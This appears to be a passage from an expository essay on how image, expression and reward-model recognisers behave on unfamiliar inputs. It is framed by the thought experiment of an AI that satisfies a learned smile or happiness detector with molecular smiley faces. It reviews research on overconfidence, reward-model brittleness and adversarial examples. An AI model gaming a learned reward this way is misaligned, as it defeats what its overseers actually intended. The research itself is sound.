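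When each example has many measurements, nearly all new examples fall outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99 per cent of the volume is in the outermost 5 per cent of the radius. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that if examples are drawn evenly from a ball with a large number of dimensions *d*, a new point almost certainly falls outside their hull unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and about 10^115 for the 784 pixels of a small picture of a handwritten digit.

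The researchers also tested real photographs, which do not fill a ball evenly. They passed ImageNet photographs through a trained network and compared its features, the internal numbers from which it computes its scores. When they used 10 of the network's 512 features, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30.

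Classifiers therefore get most held-out photographs right while extrapolating on nearly all of them. Next week's studio portrait and a molecular smiley face both lie outside the hull, so they are equally novel in the geometric sense. "Novel" is useful only if it means something else, such as coming from a different process or lying unusually far away. *Over-parameterization* (2022) allows for the second meaning by describing the extrapolation needed for ordinary test images as "significant yet limited". The geometry does little to settle the dispute over smiley faces. The need to extrapolate doesn't mean the recogniser must fail on them, since it also extrapolates on the portraits it gets right, but its success on those portraits isn't evidence about smiley faces either.

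### Why confidence can grow without limit

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given image, some units are on and the rest are off. While that pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A different pattern gives a different weighted sum. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible images into regions with flat boundaries and applies one linear formula in each.

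Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies when every pixel of an image *x* is multiplied by a growing number α. Their proof runs as follows:

1. A network with finitely many units has finitely many on–off patterns, and so finitely many regions.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it never returns.
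3. The line of images α*x* therefore crosses only a limited number of boundaries, after which it stays in one region for ever.
4. In that last region, the score of class *k* is α(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the region's list of weights for that class and *a*ₖ is a constant.
5. The class with the largest *v*ₖ·*x* leads every other class by a margin that eventually grows in proportion to α, so its probability tends to 1.

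The theorem requires a piecewise linear network in which no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues consider the second condition very likely to hold in any normally trained network. The result covers every direction except the rare ones in which two classes tie, and it requires inputs that can grow without limit. For a recogniser with a single score, the equivalent result is that the score ends up as *a* + *b*α. The recogniser becomes certain of a smile if *b* is positive and certain that there is none if *b* is negative, but the theorem does not determine which.

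The recogniser that measures only curvature *c* and skin *s* shows the effect directly because it is linear everywhere. Under the smallest-weights rule, a smiley face without skin scores 4*c* − 1, which is 11 at *c* = 3 and 39 at *c* = 10. The rule that gave great weight to skin scores the same face 4*c* − 22. It rejected the smiley face at *c* = 3 with a score of −10, but its score is positive once *c* exceeds 5.5 and reaches 18 at *c* = 10. Every rule in that family accepts a skinless mouth if *c* is greater than (*k* + 2)/4. Labelling one exaggerated smiley face as negative raises this threshold but does not remove it.

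Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. To test how much protection this limit gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still received more than 95 per cent confidence, so the limit protected these networks very little.

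A radial basis function network behaves differently because its scores depend on how close an input is to stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that it gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all of them. They also trained ReLU networks to be uncertain about noise. The average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network on noise fell from 82.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the lowest possible value with ten classes. This training also lowered the network's confidence on photographs of house numbers, from 80 to 26 per cent, but not on photographs of classrooms, where it stayed at about 74 per cent.

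### Which patterns a network can continue

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's output often becomes linear almost as soon as an input leaves the training range, rather than only at an enormous distance. They trained simple ReLU networks on known mathematical functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The paper's proof covers extremely wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps, but the pattern also appeared in ordinary networks of various sizes.

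Such a network can learn a curve inside its training data and still continue it as a straight line outside. Xu and colleagues found that their networks failed to extend squares, square roots and cosines beyond the training data. On human faces, a more curved mouth is better evidence of a smile, but at some point more curvature means the thing is not a human face. A network that has learned only the rising part of this relationship will tend to continue it, treating even more extreme curvature as stronger evidence of a smile.

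Even when the true relationship is a straight line, the network needs training examples that vary in every direction to predict accurately outside its training data. Errors there were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training, as the presence of skin does in a collection of portraits. Xu and colleagues connect this to training data that lacks some combinations of features, as when camels appear only in deserts.

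### A ceiling on the score

Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which stops scores from growing indefinitely. It subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers from each one and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network limits its expected output for every possible input. Without it, some training sets make outputs grow without limit. In tests, small networks without the step continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

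Transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision models, normally include layer normalisation. As *GEODE* (2026) explains, vision transformers apply it just before the layer that computes the scores, so the features that reach this layer have nearly the same overall size for every image. Each score is a weighted sum of these features, so it cannot exceed a limit set by the weights. The theorem of Hein and colleagues therefore does not apply to these networks.

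But a limited score can still express high confidence, since a score of 5 already means more than 99 per cent. Limiting the score also doesn't make the answer right. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from photographs of people in four ethnic categories, then tested them on people in a fifth category labelled "Others". Networks with layer normalisation did better on the omitted group than the network without it, but even the best of them explained 47 per cent of the variation in age for that group, compared with 68 per cent for the familiar groups.

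### Drift towards the base rate

Suppose a smile recogniser had to give the same answer for every photograph. Under the usual loss function, the best answer would be the proportion of smiles in the training data, so 30 per cent if 30 per cent of the photographs were smiles. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this the optimal constant solution and proposes that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to revert to it as the inputs become less familiar.

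They tested this on eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included artificially corrupted photographs, paintings and sketches of ImageNet categories, skin lesions from patients in another country, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Their score was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct source, which ranges from 0.5 when the two sets look alike to 1 when they are easy to tell apart. For classification networks, they then measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the constant answer, which is larger when the two probability distributions differ more. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions generally moved closer to the constant.

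Some of the networks estimated a quantity together with its uncertainty, and their uncertainty estimates grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the hypothesis predicts. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that outputs simply shrink towards zero. The evidence from Amazon reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues made the shift larger by keeping only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks often have low confidence on misclassified inputs even without a shift.

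Their explanation is that the weights in a trained layer respond mainly to a few combinations of features that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these combinations, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. By the end, the output depends mostly on the constants that the network adds regardless of the input. When the researchers removed the signal and left only the constants, their digit and photograph networks produced something close to the optimal constant solution. They also saw the signal shrink in a ResNet-50 and in smaller networks with and without normalisation.

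This is compatible with the theorem about growing confidence, because Kang and colleagues' proofs limit the size of the input, while Hein and colleagues let it increase without limit. In a ReLU network with no added constants, an unfamiliar pattern of ordinary brightness might score 0.02, a probability of 50.5 per cent. The same pattern made 500 times as bright would score 10, near certainty. Reversion is the better prediction for strange content of ordinary magnitude, and linear growth is the better prediction for extreme magnitudes in networks that do not normalise them.

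A base-rate guess is not necessarily cautious. If 90 per cent of the training photographs were smiles, a recogniser that reverted to the base rate would rate an unfamiliar object as 90 per cent likely to be smiling. Designers can change the default by changing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right category out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same category earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice, and the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstained.

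Language models can show a similar effect with a different default. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes versions of Llama 2 that differed only in the answers attached to the unfamiliar questions in their training data. On new unfamiliar questions, one version approached equal probabilities for all four options, and another split its probability between the two options its training data had given as answers to such questions. If smile recognisers work the same way, the labels on a few dolls and cartoons in the training data could matter more than the overall proportion of smiles.

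### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They trained a network to estimate age from faces and then added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels across the picture. As the noise increased, the network estimated older ages and its predictions moved further from the constant. The features inside the network grew instead of shrinking. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved the predictions towards the constant.

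Tests on larger models raise doubts about how widely the explanation applies. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the size of the features that various ImageNet models computed for different inputs. Random noise and other simple synthetic images often gave small features, as Kang and colleagues' explanation predicts, but natural photographs from outside the ImageNet categories tended to give larger features than ImageNet photographs. Large features do not guarantee a confident score, because the score also depends on which features are active, but features do not shrink reliably enough to keep these models' confidence low on unfamiliar objects.

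Recent work on language models suggests that verdicts on unfamiliar inputs depend on incidental features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unfamiliar inputs, including text with subtle typing errors, activate more spurious concepts inside a model. A model's confidence can also become a poor guide to whether it is right. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a measure of how well confidence predicted correctness was 0.93 when the researchers lengthened the prompts and 0.49 when they reworded them.

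*VL-Calibration* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, reviewed 1,000 answers. Wrong answers given with relatively high confidence most often came from the model inferring visual details that were absent or that it had misperceived. The review did not single out unfamiliar images, and it counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so it is only indirect evidence about smiley faces.

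### Scoring a molecular smiley face

Suppose the recogniser receives a magnified image of a molecular smiley face at ordinary brightness. The input's magnitude is then not the main concern, and the output depends on which of the recogniser's features respond. If the features for a curved mouth respond strongly and the absence of skin has little effect, the recogniser will confidently classify the image as a smile. If hardly any features respond, it will output something like the base rate of smiles in its training data. The output could also depend on a detail unrelated to the mouth. If the smiling photographs in the training set were brighter than the frowning ones, the recogniser might accept a bright smiley face and reject a dark one.

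The closest experimental comparison is the sketches and paintings of ImageNet categories, since a smiley face is in effect a drawing of a smile. Predictions for those pictures moved towards the constant, which is evidence against a confident yes. But the ImageNet classifier had to separate 200 categories and could use many textures and shapes. A smile recogniser separates two categories, mostly by the shape of the mouth, which a smiley face keeps and exaggerates. A confident yes is therefore more plausible for a smiley face than for a typical unfamiliar object.

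The makers of a particular recogniser could test it by scoring pictures of smiley faces, then removing the mouth, changing the brightness or adding realistic skin to see which change alters the score. They can run this test because Yudkowsky thought of smiley faces. For objects that nobody has thought of, they can rely only on general tendencies in how networks behave, and these are mostly averages.

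An average can hide the cases that matter, which are the few unfamiliar objects that a recogniser accepts with high confidence. Suppose its scores for unfamiliar objects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, yet about one object in a million scores above 4.75, which corresponds to a probability above 99 per cent. Kang and colleagues averaged their distances over each dataset, and the variation they plotted was between training runs, so their main results would not reveal such objects. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) examined the spread and found that standard models have a long tail of overconfident predictions even on clearly unfamiliar inputs.

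A small change to an input can also make a network much more confident. The digit network that Hein and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged only 46 per cent confidence on noise. They then searched near each noise image for one that would raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose to 100 per cent, though the new images still looked nothing like digits.

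## How recognisers of happiness and preference perform on unfamiliar data

Hibbard expected relatively simple machines to have little difficulty recognising human happiness, and he was right about posed photographs of smiling adults. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, ran five publicly released expression classifiers on FACES, a collection of 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults aged 19 to 80. The classifiers had been trained on pictures from the internet, so the portraits came from a new source, yet each classifier recognised at least 99 per cent of the happy faces. Everyone posed each of six expressions twice, so there were 342 happy faces, of which no classifier missed more than three.

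That percentage is recall, the share of happy faces that a classifier labels happy. It does not measure how often the classifier labels something else happy, which is the error that worried Yudkowsky. Tests on new data have produced a good deal of evidence about missed smiles but much less about false positives.

### Older people, children and unposed faces

Across all six expressions, Wang's classifiers were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 and over than on people aged 19 to 31. Smiles can account for very little of this gap, because even if all three missed smiles belonged to older people, a classifier would have recognised 97 per cent of theirs. Neutral expressions caused more errors. The classifiers trained on AffectNet, a large collection of labelled internet photographs, classified 62 per cent of older people's neutral expressions as sad or angry. A machine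 that took its values from such a classifier would count many older people as unhappy whenever they relaxed their faces.

Some of the age gap in accuracy comes from the photographs, since human raters were also 8.6 points less accurate on the older faces, and older adults differed more from one another in how they posed happiness, fear and anger. Much of the rest comes from each network's last layer, which turns the network's features into scores. When Wang kept the features fixed and fitted a new last layer to FACES photographs of older people, the gap fell from 11–21 points to 4 or less.

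Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, found a similar pattern in children. They tested five models that had learned almost entirely from adults. Four of the five recognised 89 to 96 per cent of children's expressions in posed studio photographs. On CAFE, a more varied collection of children aged two to eight, all five scored between 49 and 64 per cent, while untrained adults average 66 per cent. The models' most common failure came from using a dropped jaw as a shortcut for recognising surprise. When they misread open-mouthed children, they answered "surprise" 65 per cent of the time. The model that the researchers examined most closely misread some happy faces in this way.

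A new last layer, fitted to labelled photographs of other children from CAFE, raised accuracy to between 75 and 91 per cent. Labels for 10 to 25 children gave most of the improvement. But when the researchers fitted the layer to three collections of children's faces and tested it on a fourth, the average gain was 5 points at most, and two of the models got worse.

These networks are like the two-feature recogniser that measured how closely a surface resembled skin but weighted that measurement wrongly. Their features already contained most of the information needed to read an old or a young face, and a few labelled examples were enough to correct the weights. This is encouraging for any group of people whose photographs someone can label, but it helps little with objects nobody has anticipated, because the correction barely carried over from some groups of children to another.

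Unposed expressions are harder to classify than posed ones. On one set of videos of children's spontaneous reactions, the five models identified the right expression in 30 to 42 per cent of clips, while a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 34 per cent. On another set, the models detected only happiness appreciably better than chance. The models judged one frame at a time, and many frames showed children talking or moving, so a system that tracks a face across frames might do better.

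*Contrastive Language-Image Learning with Augmented Textual Prompts for 3D/4D FER* (2025) reports a more favourable result, 86 per cent accuracy, for a model trained on one collection of moving three-dimensional faces and tested on spontaneous expressions from another. But the test covers only happiness and disgust, according to *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025), and these are much easier to separate than six or seven emotions.

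A machine that values happiness also needs to know how happy someone is. One of the models in the child study rates valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an expression looks. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The model scored 0.68 on photographs from its training source, 0.21 on adults from another source and 0.22 on children. Agreement fell about as much for adults as for children, so a new source of images was enough to cause the drop, even when the age group stayed the same.

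### From one collection of photographs to another

Even a change from one set of internet photographs to another lowers accuracy considerably. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three classifiers on each of three collections and tested every version on all three. Their most accurate classifier, POSTER++, gave these results, in per cent:

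| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67 | 75 | 54 |
| RAF-DB | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| ExpW | 42 | 77 | 73 |

On each collection, the version trained on its photographs beat the other two by 15 to 25 points. Jamróz and colleagues give no separate figures for happiness, but they describe it as the easiest expression to identify. It is also the most common label in all three collections.

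A classifier loses accuracy on a new collection partly because it misreads faces and partly because it learned a different group's labelling habits. According to *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026), AffectNet's annotators agreed on only 60.7 per cent of a sample of 36,000 images. A classifier that perfectly reproduced one annotator's judgements would match another annotator about 61 per cent of the time, so a score of 67 per cent on AffectNet may be close to the best possible.

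Further training on a dataset tends to improve a model's accuracy most on that same dataset. *TAG* (2026) reports that further training on the FERPlus dataset raised a model's accuracy there by 10.5 points, but by only about half a point on two other datasets, RAF-DB and AffectNet.

The near-perfect recall on studio smiles does not extend to everyday photographs of people from around the world. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two classifiers on FairFace, a collection with balanced racial labels, and looked at faces that the classifiers had marked as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. In every group, a substantial share of these faces were visibly smiling, including 23 per cent of those that observers had labelled white, 33 per cent of those labelled Black and 38 per cent of those labelled Southeast Asian.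 These are shares of the faces marked with negative emotions, not of all smiling faces, so they would also be higher for a group whose photographs contained more smiles.

### Models that were never trained as smile classifiers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can answer questions about a face without special training on expressions. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 images from the test sets of four expression collections. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 61.6 per cent of them correctly.

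Happiness was again the easiest category. Eleven models scored above 80 out of 100 on it, and the highest score was 86. These appear to be F1 scores, because their averages match the F1 averages elsewhere in the paper. A model's F1 score falls both when it misses happy faces and when it labels other faces happy, so the better models cannot have mislabelled very many ordinary human faces as happy. This is some evidence on the error that concerned Yudkowsky, although every image in the test showed a person.

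Two models scored extremely low for happiness: GPT-4o scored 1 and GPT-5 scored 16. Zhang and colleagues call these results anomalous and attribute most of the errors to blurry images, which both models tended to label "neutral".

A general-purpose model can recognise expressions about as well as a classifier trained on labelled faces from a different collection. In *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy* (2025), Castrillón-Santana, Freire-Obregón and colleagues tested PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, without training it on expressions. It scored 48 per cent on AffectNet and 77 per cent on RAF-DB. POSTER++ scored 49 per cent on AffectNet after training on RAF-DB, and 75 per cent on RAF-DB after training on AffectNet.

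The wording of the question made a large difference. PaliGemma averaged 63 per cent over three collections when the question listed the possible emotions, and 44 per cent when it asked what basic expression the person was displaying. Another model, Florence-VL, did better with an open question, averaging 55 per cent compared with 24 per cent with the list. Anyone who used such a model as a recogniser would have to test it together with the exact question they planned to use.

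Researchers can also underestimate a model because of how they read its answers. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, revisited a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators had concluded from the models' written answers that vision-language models did not, on average, reliably beat guessing. Hallmen and colleagues instead used the probability each model assigned to the answer "yes". By this measure, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did.

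### What the annotators recorded

The people in that benchmark's portraits did not exist, so the experts could only rate how the faces looked. Most labels on real photographs are also judgments of appearance. Jamróz and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain whether a person in an internet picture felt the emotion on the label.

Khan and Stinson examined about 380 images from each of AffectNet and RAF-DB, with equal numbers for every emotion, and judged 46.5 and 35.3 per cent of them, respectively, to be posed. These percentages are rough because they relied on indirect signs, such as a plain studio background, a recognisable actor or a smile without raised cheeks. Still, training a recogniser on such pictures teaches it to count a smile for the camera as happiness.

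Psychologists disagree about how much an unposed expression reveals. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary widely between cultures, situations and even individuals in the same situation, and the same facial movements can accompany different emotions. They concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile alone.

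Their review gives empirical support to Yudkowsky's distinction between a smile and the feeling behind it, and the difficulty arises long before a machine can rewire anyone's face. *Dual Stream Independence Decoupling for True Emotion Recognition under Masked Expressions* (2026) describes recordings that isolate this difficulty, made by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Twenty-two people watched videos chosen to produce an emotion, then made whatever expression an on-screen instruction specified. If a disgusted person follows an instruction to look happy, an accurate expression classifier will label the face "happy", but a recogniser of feelings should label it "disgusted".

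Training a recogniser on more photographs labelled by onlookers cannot help it tell these apart, because the onlookers would label the disgusted person happy too. The labels would have to come from another source, such as people's own reports or knowledge of what had just happened to them. Hibbard responded sensibly by including voices, body language and the way people live, but this helps only if the labels also draw on that wider evidence.

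### Reward models and unfamiliar text

Developers of language models usually ask people for their preferences instead of reading their faces. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A reward model is a network trained on such judgements, and developers use its score to train another system or to select among its outputs. The usual training method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability:

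P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the same formula that turns a smile classifier's score into a probability. If one response scores 3 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(3 − 1), or 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

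This calculation depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The annotators' choices therefore do not determine whether a score of 5 is good or bad, or whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. A reward model can rank two bad answers correctly without its scores showing that both are bad.

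In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained to compare English summaries by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy, where guessing would score 50 per cent, and calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

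| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts made little difference to accuracy and slightly improved calibration. Translating the responses worsened both. Some of this decline may be due to the machine translation, which could have spoiled summaries that annotators had preferred in English.

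LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the responses at random. The model's confidence was least trustworthy when the damage was light, because accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell as well, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary summaries. Kang and colleagues found a similar drift towards noncommittal answers in classifiers. A probability near 50 per cent is also sensible when both responses are strings of random words.

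Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. Whether a summary is good depends on the text it summarises, so the model must have been scoring many summaries on qualities it could detect without that text. These may have included fluency and length, but the experiment did not identify them. The study tested one fairly small model, and its translated and scrambled text represents only some of the ways real text can be unfamiliar.

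The training method can also affect performance on new data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model, without a separate reward model, to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The adjusted model still contains an implicit reward, which for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)), where π is the probability under the adjusted model, π_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a constant. A response gets a high reward if the adjustment made it much more probable.

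Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preferences. On held-out comparisons from the training source, the two did about equally well, with the separate reward model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On comparisons from other sources, the separate model was ahead in more than 90 per cent of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst. This modest gap did not show up in the ordinary held-out test, just as ImageNet accuracy did little to predict how D'Amour's 50 networks would handle pixelated photographs.

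The difference also affected the systems trained with these rewards. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model for two further rounds, ranking its responses with either a separate reward model or the implicit reward. The version that used the separate reward model beat GPT-4 in 13.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 11.1 per cent for the version that used the implicit reward.

Stronger reward models show similar weaknesses in newer tests. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues built *reWordBench* (2025) by changing the text of existing comparisons in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and on some changes they did worse than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half on one difficult group of comparisons. It also helped with changes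 other than paraphrasing.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, used new prompts written by people, and most of its questions require the model to pick the best of four responses. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench, partly because the format is harder and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time instead of half. Within weeks, a reward model from the company Skywork had scored above 80 per cent, so a low score on a new test can reflect the data models are currently trained on more than any lasting limit.

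All these tests use responses collected in advance. When a developer trains a language model to increase the reward, its responses become less like those in the reward model's training data.

### Learned judgements of welfare and morality

Some researchers have trained models to judge situations described in words, which comes closer to Hibbard's later idea of happiness as satisfaction with a whole life. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which includes such a task. For its utilitarianism section, people ranked short scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. A model learns to score each scenario, using the same formula as a reward model, and passes a test item if it scores the more pleasant of two scenarios higher.

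The best model in the paper ranked about 82 per cent of pairs correctly on the ordinary test set and 67 per cent on a harder one. BERT-base, a smaller model, scored 73 and 45 per cent, the latter worse than guessing. The researchers made the hard set by keeping examples that other models tended to get wrong, so a model with the same biases is almost certain to do badly on it. The lower figures therefore exaggerate how often such a model would fail on new scenarios chosen at random. They still show that ordinary descriptions of daily life include many cases where it ranks pleasantness differently from people, even though nobody wrote the descriptions to mislead it.

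Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, produced moral judgements about actions described in a sentence. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million human judgements, and in 2021 they reported that human checkers accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its answers. They built it to handle context, and it classed helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

When the researchers put Delphi online, the public quickly found phrases that it handled badly. It could rate an atrocity as acceptable if the question added that the act would make everybody happy, probably because that phrase usually accompanies harmless actions. A person gives the phrase little weight next to the word "genocide", but few of the people supplying training judgements would have needed to consider the two together.

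The researchers' later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), more cautiously describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. Jiang and colleagues found that it generalised better than language models without this training, but had limited awareness of other cultures and pervasive social biases. Delphi was highly accurate on the kinds of question its makers collected, but within days the public was asking it other kinds.

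### Does accuracy on familiar data carry over?

The most optimistic evidence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). In *Accuracy on the Line*, they measured the accuracy of hundreds of image classifiers on data from the training source and on data from a new one. The tests covered everyday objects, satellite pictures and wildlife-camera photographs, among others. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably rescaled axes, the points usually fell close to a straight line. A classifier that was better on familiar data was nearly always better on unfamiliar data too, whatever its design.

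The expression classifiers of Jamróz and colleagues mostly follow this rule. POSTER++ was the most accurate of the three classifiers on every training collection, and also in five of the six possible transfers from one collection to another. In the sixth, training on ExpW and testing on AffectNet, it came last.

Results on children's faces fit the rule less well. In the study of five models by Hallmen, Kampa and André, LibreFace was the least accurate on AffectNet's adult faces, at 44 per cent, but the second most accurate on one of the larger collections of children's faces, at 68 per cent. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the study included so few models and the adult test had more categories.

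Even where the rule holds, it only ranks classifiers, and the best of them may still perform poorly. Accuracy is usually much lower on the new data than on the original data. After training on RAF-DB, POSTER++ was the best of the three classifiers on AffectNet, with an accuracy of only 49 per cent. Someone must also label examples from the new source to find out how far accuracy falls.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including some artificially corrupted pictures and tissue samples from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported real data on which the models that did better on familiar cases did worse on unfamiliar ones. They argued that earlier studies could miss this by comparing too narrow a selection of models. The reversal can happen when classifiers rely on a shortcut.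 For example, relying more on grass to identify cows improves a classifier's results on photographs of pastures but worsens them on photographs of beaches.

A straight-line relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also hide reversals within a dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard collections of unfamiliar images for groups that broke the rule. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the unfamiliar images, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. They selected the images for this property, so their results don't give the odds for an image picked at random. But a developer who chose a smile recogniser for its accuracy on ordinary photographs could pick the one that is worst on some kind of unfamiliar object.

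## Inputs constructed to fool a recogniser

Most of the tests on new faces and new text used inputs that nobody had designed to mislead the recogniser. But anyone who can compute a recogniser's score can search for inputs that it gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model give a wrong answer. A molecular smiley face would be an adversarial example if a machine built it because it scored well as a smile.

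### Invisible changes to a photograph

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a network classified correctly. For each picture *x*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network give *x* + *r* a particular wrong label *l*, while keeping every pixel in the permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to reduce both the size of the change and the network's error relative to the wrong label.

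"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a method for altering pictures slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The method worked on every picture tried, in every network studied. It made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and people could hardly see any difference.

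Random noise reduced these networks' accuracy far less. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Constructed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing therefore almost never finds the inputs that cause these mistakes.

Many adversarial examples also fooled networks besides the one they were built for, including networks trained on entirely different data. Digits altered to fool one small network caused an error rate of 20 per cent in another, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. The networks therefore share some of their mistakes, as the 50 ResNets of D'Amour and colleagues did.

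### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

*L* is the network's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇*L* gives, for each pixel, how quickly that error would rise if the pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each of these rates, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Every pixel therefore moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error.

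Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this works by considering the simplest recogniser, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

1. Changing the picture by *η* changes the score by the weighted sum *w*·*η*.
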